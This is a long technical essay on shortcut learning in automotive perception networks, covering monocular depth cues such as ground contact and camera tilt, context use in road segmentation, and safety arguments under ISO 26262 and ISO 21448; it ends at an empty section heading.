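# Counterintuitive Features in Deep Neural Networks and the Safety Assurance of Automotive Perception

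## How perception networks learn and how their safety is argued

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many layers and a very large number of adjustable numbers. A computer sets those numbers by training on examples. Carmakers use such networks for perception, the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a description of the scene, including where the lanes run, which objects are nearby and how far away they are. Much of this work is object detection, which finds objects in an image and marks each with a class and a box, and semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, sidewalk or person. The results feed functions such as automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car when it detects an imminent collision.

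Engineers turned to neural networks because a rule-based program would need a description, in terms of image data, of pedestrians in all their variety. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), engineers at the supplier Bosch, say in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that such a description cannot be written. A network learns from training instead, so engineers no longer choose which properties of the image the system will use, and the network may settle on properties that none of them would have thought of. Since networks first went into cars, people have disputed whether a carmaker can still argue convincingly that such a system is safe.

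### What training rewards

Training begins with recorded images and a label for each, usually made by a person, such as a box around a pedestrian or a marking of the pixels that show road. The first layer of the network multiplies the pixel values by its adjustable numbers, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. Each later layer does the same with the output of the layer before it, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible class.

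A formula called the loss then measures how badly these probabilities fit the labels. For N images x₁ to x_N with labels y₁ to y_N, the usual choice in classification is the negative log-likelihood:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the network gives to the correct label. If the label is "pedestrian" and the network gives it a probability of 0.9, the image adds about 0.11 to the sum, compared with about 2.3 at a probability of 0.1. The computer works out whether slightly increasing each adjustable number would raise or lower the loss, then moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers it. This procedure, called gradient descent, repeats over batches of images until the loss stops falling.

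The loss formula contains only probabilities and labels, so it has no term for why an answer is correct. Any regularity in the pixels that predicts the label will lower the loss, whether it lies in the object or in the scenery behind it.

For example, suppose a classifier decides between "cow" and "no cow" from two measurements. The first, s, is +1 if the image contains the shape of a cow and −1 if it does not. The second, g, is +1 if the image contains grass and −1 if it does not. The classifier computes z = a·s + b·g, where a and b are adjusted during training, and converts z into a probability of "cow" that rises with z and equals one half at zero. Suppose also that every cow in the training images stands on grass and that no other image contains grass. Then s equals g in every training image, so the loss depends only on a + b. Gradient descent therefore changes a and b by equal amounts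 at each step, and a − b keeps its initial value. A cow on a beach has s = +1 and g = −1, so z = a − b. The classifier's answer for that image therefore depends only on the starting values of a and b, and training on more images of cows on grass would not change it.

In real data, however, some cows do stand on beaches, and some cues are easier for a network to pick up than others. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) write in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a network's architecture, training data, loss and optimisation method together determine which solution is easy to learn. They note that the loss given above encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor. So the tie between shape and grass in the calculation is usually broken, but by ease of learning rather than relevance.

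### Features and shortcuts

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers in older computer vision picked out useful properties of an image with hand-made operations, such as colour analysis, edge extraction, shape matching and texture analysis, and then applied a learning algorithm to the results. An edge extractor compares the brightness of neighbouring pixels and marks the places where it changes sharply. Because its designer knows what it measures, the designer can also work out where it will fail, such as on a grey coat against grey asphalt at dusk.

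The layers of a neural network learn their own features during training. A feature here is a property of the input that the network computes and uses to produce its output. Training leaves the engineer with a list of numbers and no description of what they measure. A counterintuitive feature is one that the designers did not intend and that a person would not expect the network to use.

Geirhos and colleagues give the best-known account of how networks learn the wrong features. They trained a three-layer network on pictures of stars and moons, in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures of the same kind. When they placed the shapes elsewhere, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had sorted the pictures by location and not by shape. At least three rules fitted the original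 pictures equally well: sorting by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A test on pictures of the same kind cannot distinguish these rules, however many pictures it includes.

Geirhos and colleagues use this to classify rules by how widely they work. Some rules fit the training images but fail on new images from the same source. These rules use overfitting features, and an ordinary test exposes them. Other rules pass the ordinary test but fail when conditions change. These use shortcut features, a term now used for any feature that works only on data like the training data. The intended solution passes the ordinary test and still works when conditions change. This change is called distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a network and the data it receives in use.

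The demonstration is convincing evidence of the mechanism, because the experimenters built the misleading regularity into the data, knew what it was, and removed it. It is weaker evidence about cameras in cars. Geirhos and colleagues themselves point out that the design of a convolutional network, the type that had become standard for images, would have kept it from taking the location shortcut. Their examples from real data are more relevant. One network recognised cows on grassland but failed on cows elsewhere. Another detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals and passed its tests on these real images, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each one. Geirhos and colleagues also hold that enlarging a dataset does not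 by itself remove opportunities for shortcuts, since even very large and varied collections contain systematic biases. However, their article collects cases and does not estimate how often a carefully trained network ends up with a shortcut that matters.

### How carmakers argue that a car is safe

Two international standards each cover part of the subject. The older one, ISO 26262, deals with functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction could be a broken sensor cable, a failed memory chip or a wrong condition in the code. Engineers begin with the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each by how often the situation arises, how well a driver could control it and how severe the outcome would be. Together, these ratings give an integrity level from A to D, which determines how strict the development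 and testing must be. For software, the prescribed methods include inspecting the code and measuring how much of it the tests have run.

Code review and code coverage reveal little about a network. A network can have hundreds of millions of adjustable values, and a reviewer learns nothing from reading them. The code of a typical network is a short programme of multiplications and additions, and one image is enough to run practically all of it. Borg and colleagues, who held six workshops with the Swedish car industry, concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs". The standard did not settle some of the participants' questions, such as whether one may treat a wrong classification like a hardware failure, and what complete test coverage could mean for a network. In a survey the team ran in the summer of 2017, only 10 of 49 practitioners thought their organisation well prepared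 to verify safety-critical machine learning. The respondents were volunteers, 20 of them from the car industry, so the figure is little more than an indication of opinion at the time.

When a network misses a pedestrian, it has usually done every multiplication correctly, and nothing in the car is broken. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 did not cover hazards of this kind because it expressly excluded the nominal performance of electronic systems (ISO, 2011). A separate standard, ISO 21448, addresses them under the heading of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines this as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system's specification or performance that can lead to a wrong output even though nothing has failed. The standard's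 introduction mentions machine learning by name and includes a table that assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) criticised the preliminary 2019 version for considering machine learning only in cars whose driver still supervises the system. The 2022 edition applies to all levels of driving automation. It has been marked for revision since October 2025.

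Engineers applying ISO 21448 reason through a chain of cause and effect. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), also from Bosch, illustrates this with a road sign. Suppose a network recognises traffic signs, but its training images contained no example of a certain sign that orders drivers to stop.

The functional insufficiency is that the network does not generalise to this sign. It may have no effect for years, until the car approaches a junction with such a sign. The sign is the triggering condition, a circumstance on the road that activates the insufficiency. The network does not recognise the sign correctly, and the standard calls this wrong output an output insufficiency. If no other part of the system corrects it, the car does not stop, which is hazardous behaviour.

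Each step in the chain may or may not lead to the next. Abrecht and colleagues add that if the network mistakes the unknown sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car stops and no hazard arises. In the standard's model, a hazard leads to harm only if somebody is in the way and nobody brings the situation under control in time.

Engineers assemble the results of such analysis in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes the operational design domain, which is the set of road, weather, place and time conditions in which the system is designed to work. The top claim might be that a car will brake for pedestrians on city streets in daylight. Narrower claims about the camera, the network and the brakes support it, and evidence supports those claims in turn. According to Sämann and colleagues,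 this evidence may be statistical or may consist of well-documented design processes. A reader who doubts the top claim should be able to follow the argument down to a test result or an analysis and check it.

Unknown features cause problems at the step in ISO 21448 where engineers identify potential functional insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them. Engineers can deduce these conditions for a hand-written edge extractor from what it measures, but to list "cow on a beach" for the cow classifier, they would first have to know that it relies on grass.

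### The safety concern over counterintuitive features

Willers and colleagues include this difficulty in their list of nine safety concerns about perception networks, as SC-3, "Incomprehensible behavior". Networks extract features automatically and connect them to outputs through non-linear functions. They write that the features and their connection to the outputs are "rather counterintuitive and incomprehensible for us". It is therefore hardly possible to derive a causal relation between the image data and the prediction, and finding the causes of failures is difficult and at times infeasible. This impedes common safety engineering methods such as fault tree analysis and common cause analysis.

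A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and traces the combinations of causes that could produce it, down to causes simple enough for engineers to estimate their probability. Common cause analysis looks for any single circumstance that could defeat several safeguards the tree treats as independent. Suppose a car has two networks for detecting pedestrians, and each misses one pedestrian in a thousand. If the misses are independent, both networks will miss the same person once in a million cases. But if both rely on the contrast between a person's legs and the road surface, a dark wet street can defeat them together, and the joint rate may come close to one in a thousand. An engineer who doesn't know what the networks rely on has no good basis for choosing between the two figures.

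The revised list by Abrecht and colleagues, first published in 2023, splits and rearranges the nine concerns into fourteen, grouped by origin: the open world the car drives in, the data, the characteristics of networks, and the analysis and evaluation. The approach has had some influence on standards, including ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. "Incomprehensibility" now falls under the characteristics of networks. Abrecht and colleagues say it arises because learned feature extractors have replaced well-understood hand-made ones, and because the large number of units and non-linear steps obscures the path from feature to output. They also argue, more sharply than their colleagues had, that incomprehensibility limits evaluation mostly to statistical tests of a black box.

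That is a serious charge, since such a test measures how often a network errs but not why. Knowing which features the network uses would help where the statistical argument for testing fails, even if a carmaker tests on many images from the roads where the car will drive. Willers and colleagues give part of the explanation. A test result carries over to the road only if the training images, the test images and the scenes on the road are all independent samples from one distribution, and traffic does not meet this condition. New types of vehicle appear, and dangerous situations are so rare that a test fleet would need an impractical number of driving hours to meet them all. Engineers who add such situations to the test set by hand lose the random sampling on which the statistics depend. Two networks with equal scores may also have quite different weaknesses, a problem called underspecification.

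However, SC-3 is an expert judgement. Willers and colleagues argue from the way networks are built and give no experimental evidence for this entry. Abrecht and colleagues refined the list with feedback from driving and safety specialists. The views of people who have tried to certify such systems are worth considering, but only measurements on actual networks can show that a given pedestrian detector's features are strange, or that their strangeness has ever put anyone at risk.

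### Unknown, unlike ours, or unreliable

Discussions of this concern tend to conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that engineers do not know which features a network uses, that the features differ from those a person would use, and that the features fail under distribution shift.

A network may work flawlessly throughout its operational design domain even if its engineers don't know which features it uses. Sämann and colleagues therefore list lack of explainability separately from lack of generalisation and lack of robustness. Willers and colleagues likewise distinguish concerns that directly cause a functional insufficiency from those that make safety hard to assess. Abrecht and colleagues blur this distinction in the revised list by defining every safety concern as a source of functional insufficiency. That definition suits a gap in the training data but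 fits incomprehensibility poorly, since not being understood does not cause a network to miss anything. Their own objection to incomprehensibility is that it limits the safety argument.

Using different features from humans is not in itself a defect. Geirhos and colleagues note that the intended solution depends on who is judging, and that people may want a safety-critical system to outperform humans, which copying the human method would not obviously achieve. Familiar features can also fail. For example, a detector that recognises stop signs by their octagonal outline uses a feature any driver would name, but wet snow on the sign can hide it.

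Of the three, only failure under distribution shift is an error in itself. It is also the easiest to demonstrate, by changing the conditions and counting the mistakes. Showing that a feature is unlike those people use requires an intervention test, which changes one thing in the input and measures how the output changes. It also requires some idea of how a person would have responded to the same change.

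The claims are connected by the way people look for faults. Engineers imagine difficult scenes in human terms, such as low sun, a child behind a parked van, or a cyclist in the rain. If a network relies on roughly what a person relies on, their list has a reasonable chance of including the condition that will make it fail. But when the network's features are both unknown and unlike ours, that condition may look harmless to the engineers, who would then leave it out. Strange features therefore weaken the search for failures, but they do not establish that a failure exists.

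An error by the network does not necessarily make the car fail. Sämann and colleagues stress this distinction because a driving system has other sensors and further checks behind the network. Missing a pedestrian in one video frame does no harm if the network detects her in time in the next. Shortcuts are a problem for this argument because if something in the scene, such as an unusual surface under her feet, causes the network to miss her, it is likely to still be there in the next frames.

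## Judging distance by where an object meets the road

A single image contains no direct measurement of distance, because a small object nearby and a large one further away can cover the same pixels. Neural networks can still turn one image into a depth map, an estimate of the distance at every pixel. The best-documented account of how they do this is *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019). It studies MonoDepth, a network that learns from pairs of images taken side by side but needs only one image once trained. MonoDepth was trained on KITTI, a public collection of images recorded by cameras on a car.

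Earlier work mostly reported how accurate such depth maps were on a test set. Van Dijk and de Croon treated the network as a black box, altered the images and measured how the estimated distances changed, much as psychologists do with human subjects.

### Two cues that normally agree

Researchers of human vision list eight cues to distance in a still image, including overlap between objects, converging lines and the blue haze over distant hills. Of these, Van Dijk and de Croon expected only an object's apparent size and its vertical position in the image to matter for obstacles in KITTI, where the resolution is too low for fine texture and the distances are too short for haze.

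The distance Z follows from apparent size by

Z = f·H / h

where H is the real height of the object in metres, h is its height in the image in pixels, and f is the focal length of the camera, also in pixels. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall that covers 54 pixels is 20 m away. The formula works only if the network recognises the object as a car and has learned how tall cars are.

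Vertical position gives the distance by another route:

Z = f·Y / y

Here Y is the camera's height above the road, and y is how far below the image centre the object touches the ground. If the camera is level, the horizon runs through the centre, and nearer points on a flat road appear lower in the image. For a camera 1.65 m above the road, roughly the height used in KITTI, and a contact point 60 pixels below the centre, the distance is 720 × 1.65 / 60 = 19.8 m. The formula doesn't use the object's size, but it requires a flat road and a camera whose height and tilt are fixed or known.

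In ordinary traffic, a more distant car looks smaller and touches the road higher up in the image. As with the cow and the grass, a network could therefore use either formula, or a mixture, and score about the same on a normal test.

### Cars pasted into street scenes

To separate the cues, van Dijk and de Croon cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI images and pasted them into others where a car could plausibly be, such as an empty lane to the left. They then simulated moving each object away, in steps, to three times its original distance. At twice the distance, a real car would be half as tall in the image, and the point where it meets the road would lie halfway between its old position and the horizon. In one set of images, which served as a control, they made both changes. In a second set they moved the car up without shrinking it, and in a third they shrank it while keeping the contact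 point in place. They took the distance estimate from a flat patch on the front or rear of the car, so that a change in the car's apparent length would not distort it.

In the control images, the estimated distance stayed close to the correct one, which shows that pasting alone did not disrupt MonoDepth's estimates. When only the position changed, the estimates still increased with distance, but they were slightly too high and more scattered. When only the size changed, the estimated distance did not change at all, even for a car shrunk to a third of its size with its wheels on the same spot. The result is based on 1,862 samples.

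Size seems to have had some effect, because the estimates were more scattered in the position-only images, where size no longer matched position. But changing size alone did not shift the estimates.

Because a result from one network trained on one dataset might be peculiar to it, van Dijk and de Croon repeated the test with three more published networks, SfMLearner, Semodepth and LKVOLearner, for the conference version later in 2019. Two of these had learned from video and one partly from measured distances. LKVOLearner overestimated distance even in the control images, but none of the four networks responded to a change in size alone. Two of them paired as independent safeguards would therefore still share a cause of failure, their reliance on the contact point.

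People also judge distance by how far an object lies below eye level, as shown by an experiment with prism glasses that Van Dijk and de Croon cite. In another experiment, subjects judged the distance to cubes of different sizes. The apparent size of a cube influenced their answers even though they did not know its true size and could also see its height in the visual field. The networks likewise used vertical position, but oddly they disregarded apparent size, although KITTI is full of cars of roughly equal size.

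The reason they did so is still unclear. Van Dijk and de Croon suggest that the cause may be the lack of variety in the training images, which more varied data might fix, or the design of convolutional networks, which handle a shift in position better than a change in scale. Geirhos and colleagues had expected a convolutional design to prevent the location shortcut in their stars and moons example, yet the distance estimates here follow location closely. Evidently, a network needs to be tested for such shortcuts, even when its architecture seems to rule them out.

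### When the camera tilts

A car pitches forward when it brakes and backward when it carries a heavy load in the boot. The camera tilts with the car, so everything in the image moves up or down. A network that estimates distance from vertical position will get the distances wrong unless it detects this tilt and corrects for it.

Van Dijk and de Croon measured the correction from the depth map. They fitted a line to the estimated depth of the road surface and extended it to the point where the road would be infinitely far away. This gave the horizon implied by the network's output, which they compared with the true horizon. A regression coefficient of 1 would mean that the implied horizon moved as far as the true one, and 0 that it did not move, as if the camera were fixed.

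MonoDepth's coefficient was 0.60 on 1,892 unaltered images, with the true horizon taken from a laser scanner. The horizon in these images varied by only about 10 pixels either way, and errors in the laser reference would have lowered the coefficient. Van Dijk and de Croon therefore cut strips from the images at seven heights, up to 30 pixels above or below the centre, to imitate a tilt of 2 to 3 degrees. They knew the size of each of these shifts exactly, and the coefficient was 0.71. The other three networks also responded to the tilt but underestimated it.

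The estimated distance to obstacles also changed, even though cutting out a higher or lower strip leaves the gap between an object and the horizon unchanged. A network that measured from the visible horizon would have given the same distance each time.

In the example above, with a focal length of 720 pixels, a tilt of 1 degree moves the image by about 12.6 pixels. If the network corrects 71% of this, an error of about 3.6 pixels remains. A contact point that should be 60 pixels below the centre is then treated as 63.6 or 56.4 pixels below it, depending on the direction of the tilt, and the estimated distance becomes about 18.7 or 21.1 m instead of 19.8 m. For an object at 49.5 m, whose contact point is only 24 pixels below the centre, the same error gives 43.0 or 58.4 m.

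This simplified calculation assumes that the network applies the formula exactly, that the road is flat, and that the shortfall in the horizon carries over in full to obstacles. When a car brakes, its nose dips and objects ahead move up in the image, so the network would place them too far away just when the driver or the system is trying to stop. A loaded boot has the opposite effect, which may last for a whole journey.

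Camera roll, a sideways tilt, gave similar results. Van Dijk and de Croon cut out strips rotated by up to 10 degrees, and all four networks underestimated the angle of the road. Under roll, the error for an obstacle depends on whether it is on the left or right.

A test engineer could well list steep hills and hard braking as triggering conditions for ISO 21448. But an engineer who did not know that the network judges distance by where an object meets the road would have no particular reason to repeat the pedestrian tests with four passengers and full luggage.

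### The dark line under the car

A network can judge distance from the contact point without recognising the object, so in principle the method should work for anything that stands on the road, including things that never appeared in training. Van Dijk and de Croon tested this by pasting a fridge and a dog into a street scene. MonoDepth's depth map showed a pasted car as an obstacle, but it showed flat, empty road where the fridge and the dog stood.

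The first experiments tested how colour and texture affect the absolute relative error, which is the average difference between estimated and true distance as a fraction of the true distance. The error was 0.124 on unmodified KITTI images, 0.130 in grayscale and 0.128 with false colours, so hue made almost no difference. Painting every object in the flat average colour of its class, which removed all texture, raised the error to 0.244. With flat but unrealistic colours it was lower, at 0.192. Realistic colour was evidently unnecessary, and the pattern of light and dark seemed to matter more.

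Shape mattered little. MonoDepth detected both car-textured and plain black triangles pasted onto the road, and placed them at the distance of their lowest point. When Van Dijk and de Croon then removed the interior of a car, it still appeared in the depth map as a nearly complete object, as if the network had filled in the outline. Only the two sides remained, as separate thin objects, when they removed the car's bottom edge.

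In KITTI, nearly every car has a dark shadow beneath it. When van Dijk and de Croon drew a similar shadow under the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, although it detected the fridge only up to the line between its two doors. These pictures are demonstrations and give no failure rate. But they rule out the objection that the network had missed the fridge merely because it was a crude cut-out, since the cut-out was just as crude with a shadow.

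A press summary, TU Delft's *How deep neural networks see distances in a single image*, attributed the misses to insufficient contrast with the road. The conference version refined this explanation by varying the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge over 60 background images. On average, a completely black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the estimated distance to within 10% of that for a realistic object. A white edge with about the same contrast against the asphalt did not, so MonoDepth was responding mainly to darkness. The experiments on colour, shape and shadow all concern this one network, so their conclusions are narrower than the finding about position and size.

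This case is harder than tilt to cover in a list of triggering conditions. A driver would easily see a pale object with no dark edge beneath it, such as a white mattress lying flat on the road in daylight, so few engineers would think to include it. The error is also the most dangerous kind, because a depth map that shows clear road gives the rest of the system no obstacle to brake for.

The contact point may also be missing. Suppose a load sticks out behind a lorry, 1 m above the road and 10 m from a camera at a height of 1.65 m. Its lower edge appears about 47 pixels below the centre of the image, for which the position formula gives a distance of 25 m. Van Dijk and de Croon did not test overhanging loads, and a network might well use the lorry's wheels to judge the distance instead. But a team that knows about the contact-point cue can see that the case needs testing.

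### Moving the network to another vehicle

A carmaker that has tested a perception network on one vehicle model will want to use it in others. This may cause errors in estimated distance, because the position formula depends on the camera's height. Suppose a network has learned the formula for a camera at 1.65 m, and the carmaker mounts the camera 0.76 m higher in a truck. Objects now meet the road lower in the image, and the formula would give a distance of 13.7 m for a car that is 20 m away. Van Dijk and de Croon warned that a network that assumes a fixed camera cannot be transferred directly to a vehicle with a different camera.

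In *GVDepth*, Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024) tested how well depth networks transfer between real cars. A standard network trained on KITTI had a relative error of 6.0% on that dataset. On four datasets from other research cars, each with its own camera, the error rose to between 16% and 46%. The streets also differed, so the cameras may not explain the whole increase. But their own network, trained on the same KITTI images and given each camera's data, kept the error between 10% and 14% on the same four datasets. Most of the increase therefore came from camera geometry, which an engineer can measure with a ruler and a calibration board.

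One design deliberately uses the point where an object meets the road. For every pixel, the network predicts how high in the image the road directly below that part of the scene would appear. A formula then converts this position into a distance using the actual camera's focal length, height and tilt. The engineer supplies those camera values, so the network learns only the part that stays the same from one car to the next. A separate branch estimates distance from object size, scaled to a standard focal length.

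Each branch also gives an uncertainty, and the final distance is a weighted average in which the less certain branch counts for less:

D = (u_pos·D_size + u_size·D_pos) / (u_pos + u_size)

If size gives a distance of 20 m with an uncertainty of 1 and position gives 24 m with an uncertainty of 3, the combined estimate is (3 × 20 + 1 × 24) / 4 = 21 m.

Koledić and colleagues found that position generally carried over to new cameras better than size did. When trained on data from Waymo, a robotaxi company whose cameras sit much higher than KITTI's, a model that used position alone had an error of 8.3% on KITTI, compared with 18.2% for one that used size alone. For one car whose contact point with the road was hidden, the position branch's uncertainty was markedly higher, as one would want.

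The cue that looked like a defect in MonoDepth is a documented design choice here, with stated assumptions. But it still depends on the camera. Koledić and colleagues call it highly sensitive to calibration errors, and they had to work out the cameras' height and tilt because the published values were incomplete and sometimes wrong. A production car would need a way to detect when its own values have drifted.

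Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM3R*, used a driving simulator to vary camera height alone. They trained GUP Net, a network that predicts three-dimensional boxes around vehicles from a single image, on 25,000 images taken from the height of a passenger car. They then tested it with the camera up to 0.70 m lower, as on a small delivery robot, and up to 0.76 m higher, as on a truck. A box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the true box (shared volume divided by combined volume) was at least 0.7.

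| Average precision in the tests by Kumar and colleagues | Camera 0.70 m lower | Height used in training | Camera 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUP Net, distance learned directly | 9.5% | 53.8% | 7.2% |
| Distance from ground contact only | 1.0% | 26.6% | 5.4% |
| CHARM3R, average of both | 19.5% | 55.7% | 27.3% |
| GUP Net trained at the height of the test | 71.0% | 53.8% | 62.3% |

Errors in estimated distance were the largest source of the losses. When Kumar and colleagues replaced only the estimated distance with the true one, precision at the greater height rose from 7.2% to 39.0%. With directly learned distance, GUP Net placed vehicles on average 0.53 m too far away when the camera was lower and 0.63 m too close when it was higher. The version that calculated distance from the known camera height and the point where the vehicle meets the road made the opposite errors, placing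 vehicles on average 0.80 m too close with the lower camera and 0.55 m too far away with the higher one. CHARM3R averages the two estimates inside the network and brings the mean error to within 0.07 m of zero at both heights.

Kumar and colleagues also offer a proof that the two errors must have opposite signs. For directly learned distance it is straightforward: raising the camera moves objects down in the image, and a network that associates a lower position with a shorter distance will place them too close. The proof for the ground-contact method is less convincing. If the camera rises by ΔH, an object at distance z appears lower by f·ΔH/z pixels, and the proof drops this shift as negligible. The original position of the contact point was f·H/z pixels below the horizon, however, where H is the original camera height, so the shift is nearly half as large for a truck. If it is kept, the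 calculation becomes

f·(H + ΔH) / (f·H/z + f·ΔH/z) = z

and the error vanishes. A correctly located contact point and a known camera height give the right distance at any height. The measured error must then have some other source, perhaps that the network misjudges where vehicles touch the ground when it views them from an unfamiliar height. The measurements stand without the proof, but a safety case should not cite the opposite signs as a mathematical certainty.

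GUP Net's error is also much smaller than the position formula predicts. A network that strictly followed the formula would be wrong by about 6 m at a distance of 20 m, while GUP Net was wrong by 0.63 m on average. It must also be using other cues or correcting for most of the change. The finding about the four 2019 networks therefore does not fully apply to every network that estimates distance from a camera.

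Even the modest error ruined the precision of the boxes, and averaging did not restore it. At truck height, CHARM3R reached less than half the precision of a network trained at that height. These results come from a simulator, and Kumar and colleagues point out that almost no real dataset covers several camera heights. A carmaker who moves a network from a saloon to a van should therefore treat the old test results as evidence about the saloon only. The safety case for each vehicle should state its camera height and permitted tilt, and include tests of that vehicle at the limits.

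### Larger models and newer tests

Since 2019, researchers have built much larger networks, often called foundation models, that learn from large, varied image collections and serve many tasks. This variety might remove the dependence on a single camera position. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) tested 20 large vision models on six cues that people use: elevation, light and shadow, occlusion, perspective, size and texture density. They left each model unchanged and trained a small additional network, called a probe, to solve a task from the model's internal values. For elevation, the probe had to find the horizon. For size, it had to tell which of two objects was larger in reality.

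Depth Anything V2, a model built to estimate depth, had the best average, and newer models generally did better than older ones. None of the 20 models was consistently strong on all six cues. Models that did well on the cues also tended to estimate depth well. But a successful probe shows only that a model's internal values contain the information, so a model whose values reveal the horizon may still not use it to correct for tilt.

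This gap exists in at least one family of models. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) tested eleven models that give text answers to questions about images, using scenes rendered so that vertical position or size suggested the wrong object was closer. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, chose correctly in only 42.8% of the scenes with misleading position, below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet a probe read the correct order from the model's internal values in 99.0% of such scenes. When Zou and Marttinen strengthened that internal signal, the share of correct answers rose to 71.4%.

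Misleading position harmed performance more than misleading size did in eight of the eleven models. Training might favour position because it is a better guide to distance in photographs of real rooms. Among pairs of objects that clearly differed in vertical position within the image, the lower one was closer in 76.3% of cases, while the larger one was closer in only 58.1%. These models do not drive cars, and size did influence their answers, unlike those of the 2019 networks. Still, the preference for vertical position has now appeared in two quite different kinds of system.

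Tests of current depth models concentrate on unusual camera positions. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) still lists differences between cameras as one of the main difficulties in estimating distance in metres. It describes two remedies, which are converting all images to one standard camera and having the network infer the camera's properties from the image. Both correct for the lens but not for the camera's mounting height. Inference can also fail. When Koledić and colleagues ran UniDepth, which infers the camera's properties, on images from a research car's side cameras, it inferred those properties incorrectly and its error exceeded 70%.

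Roll also remains a weakness. *Breaking the Horizontal Prior* (2026) shows that Depth Anything 3, a leading depth model, blurs object boundaries when the camera rolls or tips over, though the evidence is only example images from an online demonstration. For drones, *AerialMetric* (2026) reports that the accuracy of two leading models, MoGe2 and UniDepthV2, drops steeply as the altitude rises from 80 to 120 m, and attributes their failures to training on images taken near the ground. Additional training on aerial images largely removed the problem. Car cameras sit far lower, but the drop shows that a large training set does not by itself prepare a model for every viewpoint.

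Unfamiliar objects seem to cause less trouble than they once did. *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (2025) tests depth models on objects bent into strange shapes or placed where they do not belong, much like a fridge on a road. DepthPro, UniDepthV2 and MoGe performed reasonably well in the few examples tried, and strange shapes raised the error more than strange places did. One of these models may therefore detect the fridge without any help from a shadow. Testing this takes an afternoon, and the test set should include the pale objects too.

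## Telling road from sidewalk by the cars in the picture

Road and sidewalk are often the same grey and differ in height by only a few centimetres. A semantic segmentation network has to separate them pixel by pixel. Cars are an easy hint in street photographs, because the surface under a row of them is nearly always road. Researchers call such hints context, which is anything in an image that helps to identify an object without being part of it. MonoDepth's cue for distance was at the bottom edge of the object, whereas a context cue may be on the other side of the picture.

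In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) measured how heavily networks depend on context. They removed one object from an image, filled the gap with background, and compared the network's output for the rest of the image before and after.

### Removing one object at a time

The dataset came with an outline of every object. Shetty and colleagues widened the outline by a few pixels, blanked out everything inside it and used a second network to fill the hole with plausible background. The second network had no access to the one under test, so it could not be trained to fool that network. The researchers did not remove objects that covered more than 30% of the image, because the second network would have had to generate most of the scene. They also never removed large background classes such as road and sky.

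For a class A and a removed object B, their measure is

AR(A, B) = (images in which removing B changes the IoU of A by at least α) / (images that contain both A and B)

IoU is again intersection over union, here for regions of pixels instead of boxes. α is a fixed threshold. If 200 images contain both a car and a sidewalk, and removing the car changes the sidewalk's IoU by α or more in 44 of them, AR is 22%.

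They applied the measure to UPerNet, then a new segmentation network, which was trained on indoor and outdoor scenes from the ADE20K dataset. Removing cars affected the network's segmentation of road in 21% of cases and of sidewalk in 22%. In one example, after the car was removed, the network marked a sidewalk on a street that had none.

Some dependencies were harmless. Removing a plant affected its pot in 50% of cases, usually because an empty pot looks much like a trash can. The measure also counts improvements. For example, the network segmented the ceiling light better without the lamp in the room. Most changes were for the worse, but Shetty and colleagues do not state α, so the 21% and 22% are measures of how often the output changed noticeably, not how many pixels were mislabeled.

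### Edited and unedited images

Filling a hole leaves traces, and the network might have responded to these instead of to the missing car. Shetty and colleagues argue against this because traces should disturb every class after every removal, but most pairs of classes showed little or no effect and a few showed a large one. They also left the car in place and blanked and filled a patch of the same shape in the mirror-image position. The output was virtually identical to that for the original image.

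Neither argument is conclusive. A car stands on the road and often beside the sidewalk, so any traces left by removing it would lie next to those two classes. The mirrored patch is a good control only if it also falls on the street. The paper gives this control for individual pictures but doesn't count results over the whole dataset.

Unedited photographs avoid the problem. UPerNet reached an IoU of 0.86 for road and 0.67 for sidewalk in 258 images with cars, compared with 0.68 and 0.40 in 149 images without cars.

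But pictures without cars may differ in other ways. They may show footpaths in parks or village lanes without a kerb, which are harder to segment with or without a car in view. The same error also lowers the IoU more on a narrow sidewalk. If a network shifts a sidewalk 100 pixels wide sideways by 5 pixels, the IoU is 95/105, or 0.90. On a sidewalk 20 pixels wide, the same shift gives 15/25, or 0.60.

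The edited images do not have this weakness, because the street, the light and the width of the sidewalk stay the same when the car is removed. The unedited images contain no traces of filling. If context played no part, the editing and the choice of photographs would each have to have produced the same effect by accident. It is reasonable to conclude that UPerNet used cars to tell road from sidewalk. It is less certain how much of the drop from 0.67 to 0.40 this explains.

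### The missing computer mouse

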